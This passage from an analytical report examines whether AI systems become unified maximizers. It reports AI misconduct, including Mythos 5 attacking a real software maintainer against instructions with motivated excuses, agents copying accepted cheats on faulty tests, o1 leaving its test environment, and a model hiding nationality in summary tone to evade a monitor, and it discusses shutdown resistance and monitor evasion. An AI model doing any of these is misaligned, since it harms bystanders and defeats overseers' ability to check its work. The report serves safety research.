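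It would show up only if the tests gave it a reason to act on that goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a clear correct result, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended aims. They also split the bias itself:

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first part is the average gap between what the model does and what training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. Better models can shrink the first part and the variance, but the second part remains if the reward was badly chosen. If developers rewarded the shop's agent only for passing tests, a highly capable version might reliably delete the failing ones. The researchers believe that their tasks had no meaningful gap of the second kind, so their results don't show how common such failures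 would be.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect scattered failures. A language model moves through a vast space of possible internal states, and almost none of the rules that could govern its path would maximize one fixed quantity, so developers have to train a model to be a maximizer. This is right, but as the critics observed, almost every useful property is also rare and has to be trained, including the ability to write correct code. Developers do train models to have those properties, so we can't predict from a property's rarity whether they will fail to achieve it.

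### Stable rankings, unstable actions

Larger models were more coherent in the utility experiments but showed no consistent improvement in the error experiments. These results are compatible because an agent can have stable preferences and still make inconsistent errors. The coding agent that passes each test 80% of the time might choose "all tests pass" over "some tests fail" every time someone asks. Its ranking would be stable, but its error-incoherence would still be 0.8 because it lacks the skill to get what it ranks highest.

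A model's average choices can fit a utility function even if its individual choices often form cycles, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Suppose a model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 60% of the time. If the three outcomes have equal variances, the fitted utilities imply that it should pick x over z about 69% of the time. A model that does so fits a utility function perfectly. It would also get a perfect score on Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy test, which counts only which outcome wins more often. But asking it about each pair once would produce a cycle about 22% of the time, almost as often as coin tosses would. The largest models are much more decisive than this on average, so the problem mainly affects their close calls.

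The model's input also changes more in an agent's loop than in a questionnaire. In a questionnaire, the model answers each short forced-choice question without seeing its other answers. By the sixth step of the shop repair, it is reading its own earlier guesses, two files of code and an error message, and any of these can shift the next action. One wrong guess in step 2 could change the rest of the attempt, even if the model's ranking of the possible outcomes never changed.

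To test whether a model's ranking of outcomes guides its actions, researchers would have to compare its stated preferences and its actions on the same outcomes. They could ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, then give it a long task in which its actions bring about one or the other. They would need to make both outcomes equally easy to achieve, so that a lack of skill doesn't look like a preference. They would also need to repeat the task with different wording and no instruction that favours either outcome.

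## Whether engineering pressure favours unified maximizers

A *unified maximizer* is a system whose behaviour as a whole aims to increase one quantity. AlphaZero comes close, because all it does is try to win the game. In other systems, engineers have mostly used single numbers inside particular components, and they have often added, removed or moved these numbers.

| Case | Numbers it has | What else does the work | What engineers changed |
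|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess programs | Training reward, run-time value | A policy that proposes moves, tree search | Added predictions of score, draws and game length |
| Agents with world models | Training reward, with a critic (DreamerV3) or a run-time value (MuZero, TD-MPC2) | Learned predictions of what follows an action | Trained the world model on recorded video (Dreamer 4) |
| Vehicle planners | Hand-written run-time score, or a training reward and critic (CaRL) | Traffic forecasts, a list of candidate trajectories | Ranked the rules, simplified the reward, trained networks on the score |
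| Layered robots | None | Behaviours with fixed priorities | Added maps, planners and behaviour trees |
| Robots trained by imitation | None at first | Human demonstrations | Added a reward and a critic, sometimes a run-time ranking |
| Language model training | Training reward, with a critic in PPO | Prediction of text | Dropped the critic, then restored it for some long tasks |
| Theorem provers | Training reward, with a run-time value in AlphaProof and Aristotle | Lean's checks, written plans | Wrote whole proofs without search, sometimes with a value to pick which one to repair |
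| Language model agents | Training reward in the past, a utility function fitted to questionnaire answers | Prediction of text, instructions, tool results | Wrote down priorities, sometimes scored several drafts |

A fitted utility function appears only in the last row because that is where researchers looked for one. The table covers well-documented designs, not a random sample, so counting rows wouldn't reveal a trend. The last column is more useful because it shows that engineers added a number when they wanted robots to outperform their demonstrators and removed one when a critic took too much memory. But outside board games, none of the numbers they added ranks everything the system might do. RynnValue's estimates in seconds and AlphaProof's estimates of remaining steps apply only to an assigned task.

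Pressure to use a score in one component is therefore weak evidence of pressure to make the whole system pursue one goal. Commercial pressure is different because a company can profit from an autonomous product regardless of its internal design.

### Why engineers add a number, and why they remove it

A self-driving car can follow only one trajectory, so its planner has to settle the trade-off between speed and comfort. A single score does this for any set of candidate trajectories, including ones the designers did not anticipate. Rulebooks and behaviour trees can settle it by ranking the goals, but someone has to choose the order in advance.

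Long tasks require credit assignment, because a final reward doesn't show which step went wrong. In Scale AI's experiments, critics helped more as attempts got longer, so the pressure to use them will probably grow as developers give agents longer tasks. However, this is pressure to estimate a scalar value during training, and the finished agent can run without that estimate.

Engineers also need to know whether this month's version is better than last month's, so they pick a benchmark score. That score can easily become a training target, as NAVSIM's driving score did.

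The biggest obstacle to using a single number as the objective is that people can't write down everything they want. Some cars trained on Roach's detailed driving reward learned to wait through green lights. Even when the objective is clear, estimating its value can take a lot of compute, and the estimate can be wrong. DeepSeek struggled to train a value model to score partial answers, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning can be 99% only a few moves before it loses.

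Training on a reward also requires some existing skill. A language model has to get some answers right before GRPO can help, and it learns most of the skill for that by predicting text, just as a robot learns most of its skill by copying people.

Separate parts are also easier to test, as long as they don't interfere with each other the way subsumption layers did. An engineer who changes one weight in a summed objective has to recheck every behaviour that depends on the sum.

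### The money pump

All this would matter less if there were a deeper reason for capable systems to become maximizers. The best-known proposed reason is the *coherence argument*, which *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) illustrates with an example about fruit.

Suppose a trading program prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. It owns an apple and will pay a cent for any swap it likes. It pays one cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has the same apple and three cents less, and a trader could repeat the cycle until the program ran out of money. No utility function can represent its preferences, because that would require

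$$u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{pear}) > u(\text{quince}) > u(\text{apple}).$$

This trap is called a *money pump*, and the coherence argument generalizes from it. If an agent's choices don't maximize expected utility, the agent will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. A very capable AI wouldn't do that, so it must be an expected utility maximizer.

Rohin Shah's objection, which came up earlier with the twitching creature, is that every possible agent passes this test. Let $h$ be the entire history of the world so far and $a$ an action, and define

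$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent in fact takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Whatever the agent does maximizes $U$. The fruit-trading program might have wanted exactly that round of swaps. Katja Grace, reporting the objection in an AI Impacts essay, compares this to paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The airline hasn't tricked a traveller who wanted a holiday. Calling the three cents a loss assumes that the program cares only about what it ends up with.

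Training could make that assumption true. If developers reward a shopping agent for the goods and money it has at the end, they discourage it from trading in circles. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how people train AI rather than on what rationality requires. In the discussion under the AI Impacts essay, Shah explained that he rejects only the inference that a superintelligent system must care about something. He suggested that a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything. He accepts that an agent that already cares about fairly simple things has reason to pursue them consistently.

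### A force of unknown strength

Grace replies that coherence arguments can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Suppose an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evening access, when an ordinary membership cost $5. These choices are consistent if the assistant simply likes agreeing to offers. But if it prefers better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is failing by its own standards and has a reason to change.

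She expects such an agent to end up with similar preferences but fewer conflicts. An agent that would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about 12, and is unlikely to start valuing its exact history of trades. It should also get more done, as a company does when it stops switching between chief executives with opposite plans.

The pressure could act through the agent itself, its developers, or competition with more coherent agents. AI Impacts notes that an agent will reform itself only if it notices the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, and it treats the loss as a reason to change rather than deciding that losing money is fine because it liked every trade. It must also be able to alter its own preferences. OpenAI's Codex loop adds text to a prompt without changing the network's weights, so a coding agent of this kind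 can't make lasting changes to its preferences that way. Its developers can retrain it, so the pressure would act mainly through them.

Nobody has measured how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Richard Ngo, another commenter on the AI Impacts essay, doubts that the idea is clear enough to apply to real agents. He compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Health points have something to do with health, and we could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a good theory of health points could still help doctors decide whom to treat first.

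Both points apply to the systems in the table. A fitted utility function can help predict which of two outcomes a language model will pick. An engineer who wants to know why Leela misses a sacrifice has to examine its policy, value estimate and search separately.

### An agent that can't be pumped and has no utility function

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the mathematics doesn't support the coherence argument's first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function represents an agent's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy the four classical axioms described earlier. Their theorem doesn't involve losing money. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that lose out for no gain, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Other theorems show that a bookmaker can offer bets that guarantee a loss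 to anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but these theorems don't limit what an agent may want.

Money pumps are meant to fill this gap by showing that an agent loses money by breaking the axioms. Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Someone offered two identical piles of ten dollar bills is *indifferent*, and adding a dollar to one pile makes them prefer that pile. The same person, offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, may have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not give them one. This is a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such a gap has no utility function.

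A trader might be able to exploit the gap. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it might trade them for it. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it might then trade the album for the egg, which leaves it with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Following this rule doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

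Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X for a later choice between Y and Z. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to choose Z. Z can't be worse than Y, because it would then be worse than X too, and the agent would have kept X.

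So an agent can protect itself from this kind of money pump without becoming an expected utility maximizer. This is a serious problem for the claim that capable agents *must* maximize, but it leaves open whether engineers will build agents with preferential gaps. The gaps could also be hard to spot. Once the agent has the album, it acts as though it prefers the album to the egg, so anyone who saw only that trade could mistake it for a maximizer. Researchers could look for gaps in language models by giving them forced choices, adding a dollar to one option, and checking whether the models' choices shift.

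### Does choosing one action require one measure?

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, bases his argument for a single measure on how animals control their behaviour. A person deciding between the couch and the gym can do only one, so the reasons on each side have to combine into one decision. A single overall signal would combine them, and Byrnes hasn't heard of another solution that makes sense to him.

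Byrnes suspects that even bacteria work this way, though he admits that this is speculation. A bacterium swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so on average it drifts towards better places. He can't see how a bacterium could seek food and avoid toxins at the same time without combining both into one measure of how well it is doing.

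Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a model of the brain as two interacting systems, one that learns and one that steers. In the model, the cortex proposes a thought, such as going to the gym, and hundreds or thousands of predictors estimate what will follow, such as a sweet taste or tears. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine these estimates into one signal that keeps or discards the thought. The chess engine Leela similarly combines its predictions of a win, a draw and a loss into one value before it picks a move.

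A single signal doesn't have to produce an obsession. Suppose it is the sum

$$\ln(\text{hours spent eating}) + \ln(\text{hours spent gaining status})$$

and an animal has ten hours to divide. Five hours of each gives 3.22, while nine and one gives 2.20. Each extra hour on the same activity is worth less, so the animal does best by splitting its time evenly.

Many neuroscientists think that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, represents the value of different goods in a common currency. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain doesn't normally choose by computing such values. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car can take the orange without working out what either is worth. People also spend a long time comparing brands of tuna to save less money than their time is worth, which would be odd if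 the brain routinely put time and money on one scale.

Simple rules can explain many choices without assigning values to the options. In the *priority heuristic*, a person compares two options on one feature and moves to the next feature only if the first doesn't decide between them. This accounts for several well-known patterns in how people choose between gambles, including some preference cycles like the fruit trader's. Brain activity that rises with value isn't decisive evidence that the brain computes values, because attention and planned movements often rise with value too. Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do, much as REINFORCE adjusts a policy without estimating values.

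Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, add that animals can make simple value-based choices without the orbitofrontal cortex when they have experienced the values directly. They describe an emerging view that the region represents the structure of a task, which would make it more like part of a world model than a value function.

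This evidence doesn't refute Byrnes. Hayden and Niv wrote an opinion paper, and they accept that the brain can compute values when it needs to. Their criticism concerns the value of a single item, such as an orange, rather than an estimate of all future reward. Byrnes also places the final signal mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so doubts about the orbitofrontal cortex don't settle whether that signal exists.

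The simulated animal that Edmund controlled is a more direct problem for Byrnes's argument, because it balanced its needs using a ranked list rather than a common measure. Such lists get harder to write as the number of needs grows, so his argument is probably stronger for a general-purpose mind than for a bacterium.

In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, Byrnes applies his model to AI and expects future systems that work like brains to have explicit reward functions. He considers today's language models a different kind of system, with large gaps in planning and carrying out long tasks. OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes problem makes those gaps look smaller, at least where a program can check the result. Current agents are still weak evidence about his main prediction, because that prediction is about a different design.

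### Bounded services or autonomous agents

A whole system could also stay divided because people build it from many parts with limited jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) predicted that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation, design and programming. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do almost anything without a single agent in charge, although agents would be among its many products.

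Drexler argues that such a system need not maximize a utility function even if every agent in it does. A standard example from voting theory shows how this can happen. Suppose three agents vote on plans x, y and z:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z |
| B | y | z | x |
| C | z | x | y |

Each agent has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The group's majority preferences therefore form the same kind of cycle as the fruit trader's.

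Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI systems which act on their own will outcompete those that only give people information. One reason is speed. If a person accounts for a fraction $p$ of the time a decision takes, and the software's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{p + (1-p)/s}.$$

With $p$ at 0.5, software that is ten times faster makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast software can at most double the speed of the process. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player could consult a computer, people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

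Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should at least match a tool. But Gwern counts even a network's selection of which parts of its input to focus on as a kind of action. By that standard a translation program is partly an agent, so this part of the argument supports flexible computation more than autonomy in the world.

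Holden Karnofsky, whose case for tools Gwern quotes, gives Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes at run time and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. The Codex loop, by contrast, takes actions without a run-time score. Gwern's argument is about whether a person or the AI acts, so even if it is completely right, it doesn't follow that the agents that outcompete tools will be unified maximizers.

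Systems built by 2026 support Gwern's view on autonomy, since coding agents and the h1 prover work through many steps without asking anyone. Drexler's picture of specialized services looks less accurate, since one general language model can write code, prove theorems and control a robot. Drexler later acknowledged that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought.

He was closer to right about how people use these models. Codex's loop ends when the model reports back to the user, and the next request can be unrelated. Developers also divide large jobs among many agents, as OpenAI did when it used about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem.

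A team like this is more unified than Drexler's marketplace of services because all its agents work on the same assignment. It may still have no single number that ranks everything it could do. Agents can divide up a proof, exchange lemmas and check each other's work with only a written goal in common. If developers scored each agent's contribution to the final result and trained on those scores, the team would become more like a single maximizer, even though it consisted of thousands of parts.

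### What companies gain

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies make their models more agentic because it is good business and users want it. It also predicts that models will become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That case shows persistence within one task, but not that o1 would pursue the same outcome in its next task.

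Customers have good reason to pay for a coding agent that persists, since one that gives up halfway isn't much use, but they have less reason to want an agent that carries a goal of its own from job to job. A company that sells one model to millions of people needs it to help rival firms with their marketing and opposing campaigners with their speeches. This commercial pressure favours autonomy but discourages giving the model a fixed ranking of outcomes in the world.

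A company can also select for one number without building it into the product. If it keeps whichever version of its model earns the most, revenue shapes the model much as the count of matings shaped Edmund's thresholds. This can happen even if the model doesn't represent revenue.

Engineering pressure towards a unified maximizer would probably increase if customers delegated whole businesses instead of single tasks. An agent that ran a shop for a year would have to trade off prices, stock, repairs and advertising, and its owner would probably judge it by profit. Developers could then train it on profit too, using that one number to settle trade-offs, assign credit and measure progress for nearly everything the agent does.

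## What each design would mean for risk

Suppose a developer trains an agent to run a shop and rewards it for the year's profit. The usual argument that such a maximizer is dangerous has four steps:

1. Profit is an imperfect objective, because it leaves out things the owner cares about, such as honest advertising.
2. The agent optimizes strongly, which means it compares or tries a huge number of plans.
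3. Some of the best-scoring plans exploit the gap between profit and what the owner wants.
4. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any plan, so the agent has reason to pursue them as well.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay.

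Strong optimization matters because a flaw that rarely shows up in a weak system can dominate a strong one. Say one plan in 1,000 exploits the gap and outscores every honest plan. An agent that considers $n$ random plans and picks the best will choose an exploit with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n,$$

which is 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000.

The value function from the five-square corridor gives the shop agent a reason to resist shutdown. If the agent expects a reward of 1 every day and discounts by 0.99 per day, running indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while being switched off is worth 0. Any action that prevents shutdown and sacrifices less than 100 in discounted reward therefore raises the agent's score, although nobody gave it survival as a goal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio calls such aims *instrumental goals*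 because they help achieve almost any other goal.

This argument requires more than a value function. AlphaZero has one and uses it to search extensively, but its objective is exactly what its designers wanted, and its only possible actions are legal moves in a board game. The shop agent is more worrying because its objective is vague and it can act on bank accounts, suppliers and its own computer.

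### Which steps need a value estimate at run time

| Step | With a run-time value estimate | With reward only during training |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect objective | Errors in the estimate add to flaws in the reward | Flaws in the reward |
| Strong optimization | Continues in use and grows with more search | Mostly happens during training |
| Exploiting the gap | Search can find exploits that never came up in training | The policy repeats or extends exploits that training rewarded |
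| Instrumental goals | Follow from the calculation, if the agent can predict and prevent shutdown | Have to come from training, generalization or imitation |

None of the steps strictly requires a run-time estimate. The simulated car that waited through green lights, for example, had only learned a habit that its reward favoured. The estimate mainly adds flexibility, because an agent that can score new plans can use an exploit it has never practised.

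Bengio and Turner disagree about how far reward training alone can take a system through the last step. Bengio argues that a trained network keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, so we can predict what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Turner's argument at the start of this report is a reason to be careful with that prediction, because training on a number doesn't by itself make a system pursue the number. Both agree that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, but they disagree about how safely we can extrapolate from it to new situations.

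### The advantage of a number you can find

If a system chooses by an explicit value, engineers can inspect, limit or replace that value, as Leela's users do when they change how much a draw counts. A language model's aims are spread across its weights and its prompt, so to change them developers have to retrain the model or hope that it follows new instructions. Vamplew's case for keeping objectives separate also relies on explicit values being easier to inspect and change.

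Inspection shows what a system expects, but not whether it is right, as KataGo's confidence in lost games showed.

Limiting an agent's reward reduces risk less than it seems to. Suppose the shop agent's reward stops rising once profit reaches $100,000. The agent has no reason to seek more profit than that, but if it is 99% sure of reaching the limit, it can still increase its expected reward by taking control of the owner's accounts to become 99.9% sure.

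An agent that scores possible futures by its current value function will usually give a low score to one in which it pursues a different function. If it can foresee and prevent that change, it has the same reason to resist it as to resist shutdown. Leela can neither foresee nor prevent changes to its settings, which is a large part of why changing them is safe.

### Reward hacking can spread to other behaviour

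Language model agents usually don't have a single number to maximize at run time, but training can still teach them to exploit flaws in how their work is scored. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) describes a task in which a program can check both whether a model's code passes the tests and whether its mathematics is correct. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the example solutions they were trained to imitate contained cheating. Reinforcement learning then made the cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of problems.

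In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns reward hacking can also become misaligned in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced this in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Training in environments without exploitable flaws reduced the problem, as did *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable.

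That second remedy works by changing the instructions that accompany the cheating. The model seems to learn what sort of behaviour is expected of it, and the prompt affects what it learns. If reward hacking simply turned a model into a reward maximizer, a sentence in the training prompt shouldn't make much difference to how it behaves elsewhere. What the model learns isn't easy to control, though. *Shallow Beliefs* also describes training models on synthetic documents meant to implant a protective belief. Tests suggested that the models had absorbed the belief, yet reward hacking still made them more misaligned.

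Imitation is another possible source of unwanted aims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that break safety rules to protect other AI systems, which doesn't seem to help with any goal a user gave them. Human writing is full of examples of loyalty and self-preservation, so a model could learn such behaviour from it without reasoning that the behaviour is useful.

### When judgement and conduct come apart

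In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. In the most serious case, the model went outside the test and targeted a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off.

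In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation with simulated responses. They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample. When the team also added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

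Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

Mythos 5 often justified continuing by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured finishing the task, although they knew little about how Anthropic trained the model.

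The errors are all in the same direction, so they don't look like the scattered failures that Hägele and colleagues measured. The model's apparent aim was to complete one assigned task, which isn't good evidence of a unified maximizer either. As in the household robot experiments, the model's answers were a poor guide to its actions.

Later models did better in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

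### Cheating that passes between agents

Risk can also arise from how agents interact, even if each behaves well alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test, though its instructions forbade this.

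OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. The network and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

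Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, or the record may simply show them a method that works. There is evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code shown was identical. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway.

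Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network always cheated. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating reached 30% within a few rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Neighbours can resemble each other for other reasons, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect than this comparison.

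The habit of cheating seems to depend largely on the text in an agent's context. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on the second problem.

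Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved a faulty programming test, so the rates don't measure how common such outbreaks are in ordinary use. The experiments do show that a group can go wrong even when no agent has a lasting goal, and that testing agents one at a time can miss it.

### Optimizing less

If the danger comes from choosing the plan with the very highest score, a system could settle for one that is merely good. A *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2015, starts from a source of ordinary actions, such as a policy trained to imitate people. It ranks those actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can then become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was originally:

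$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(a) \le \frac{P_{\text{original}}(a)}{q}$$

Suppose a human shopkeeper would choose a fraudulent plan one time in a million. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of human plans will choose that plan at most one time in 10,000. A maximizer would choose the plan every time if the plan scored best.

Robot engineers already do something similar for other reasons. When RynnValue picks the best of four movements proposed by an imitation policy, it can make any movement at most four times as likely as it would be under the policy alone. Its tests measured task success, so they don't show whether the limit makes a robot safer.

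The mathematical guarantee holds, but it offers little protection if the original policy is often harmful, and it weakens over long tasks. If the shop agent separately picks from the top 1% at three successive decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to a million (100 × 100 × 100) times as likely as under the original policy. The agent also gives up most of the benefit of plans that no person would have thought of.

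### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*), shortens how far ahead the training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with

$$r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{approval}},$$

where the second term is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer therefore takes over the job of a value function, but has to judge the plan in advance and can't wait to see how it turns out.

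One test of MONA illustrates this. An agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. If pushing in one box takes 5 moves and blocking the camera to push in both takes 15, the agent earns 0.95 or 1.85, so ordinary training rewards blocking the camera more. Under MONA, the later points don't count towards blocking the camera, so it brings only the move penalty, and the overseer has no reason to approve it.

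Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models on two-step tasks. In one, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivially easy tests and then bad code. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote code that did better on independent tests.

In the other, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example, by describing identical finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible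 without using nationality.

These results are clear, but they come from small settings designed to show the problem. The protection also disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals came back.

MONA has no effect on cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the expected test answers directly into its code, which is close to the cheat that spread among Vaid's agents. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from reward, so a model could still carry out long schemes it learned by imitation. And an overseer is unlikely to approve a move as surprising as AlphaGo's best moves. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method for future superhuman systems rather than current ones.

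### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio draws a more radical conclusion, which is that the most capable models shouldn't be agents at all. He and others proposed "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the current case for its safety. The design has three parts:

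1. A program labels the training text by source. "The earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the earth is flat", so the model has to explain the sentence and not imitate it.
2. A network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions.
3. Separate code uses the predictions. It blocks an answer or action if the Predictor's estimate of the added risk of harm exceeds a set limit.

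The third part controls safety with a single number, used as a veto rather than maximized. People can read the limit and change it, which keeps the main advantage of an explicit value.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most

$$C \times R.$$

Before any training, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that would fit the training data equally well. $C$ is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

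The risk then depends on whether the two numbers are that small. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, that very few would do this by accident, and that training doesn't encourage it. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements. The labelling step also has no finished algorithm yet, only a list of requirements.

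The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors working together. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor, which matters because customers want AI to do work as well as make predictions. *AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes a software patch while the Predictor estimates the consequences. If the agent keeps revising its proposals until one passes, it may find one whose danger the Predictor misses, just as a search through enough plans finds one that exploits the flaw in a profit target.

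### Precautions that don't depend on the design

Cheating that spreads through a shared record needs different remedies. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Developers should therefore find faulty tests before agents see the results, and evaluate agents in groups as well as alone.

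Monitoring is useful against both maximizers and muddled agents, but it can fail. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection, for instance by compressing malicious code so that a scanner misses it. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a monitor may accept a model's invalid excuse for its attack.

Restricting what an agent can reach reduces risk whatever the cause of its behaviour. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack a stranger's software project, whether it is maximizing a score, misreading its situation or copying a teammate. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. The shop agent can't be restricted that much, because it has to reach customers, suppliers and a bank to do its job.
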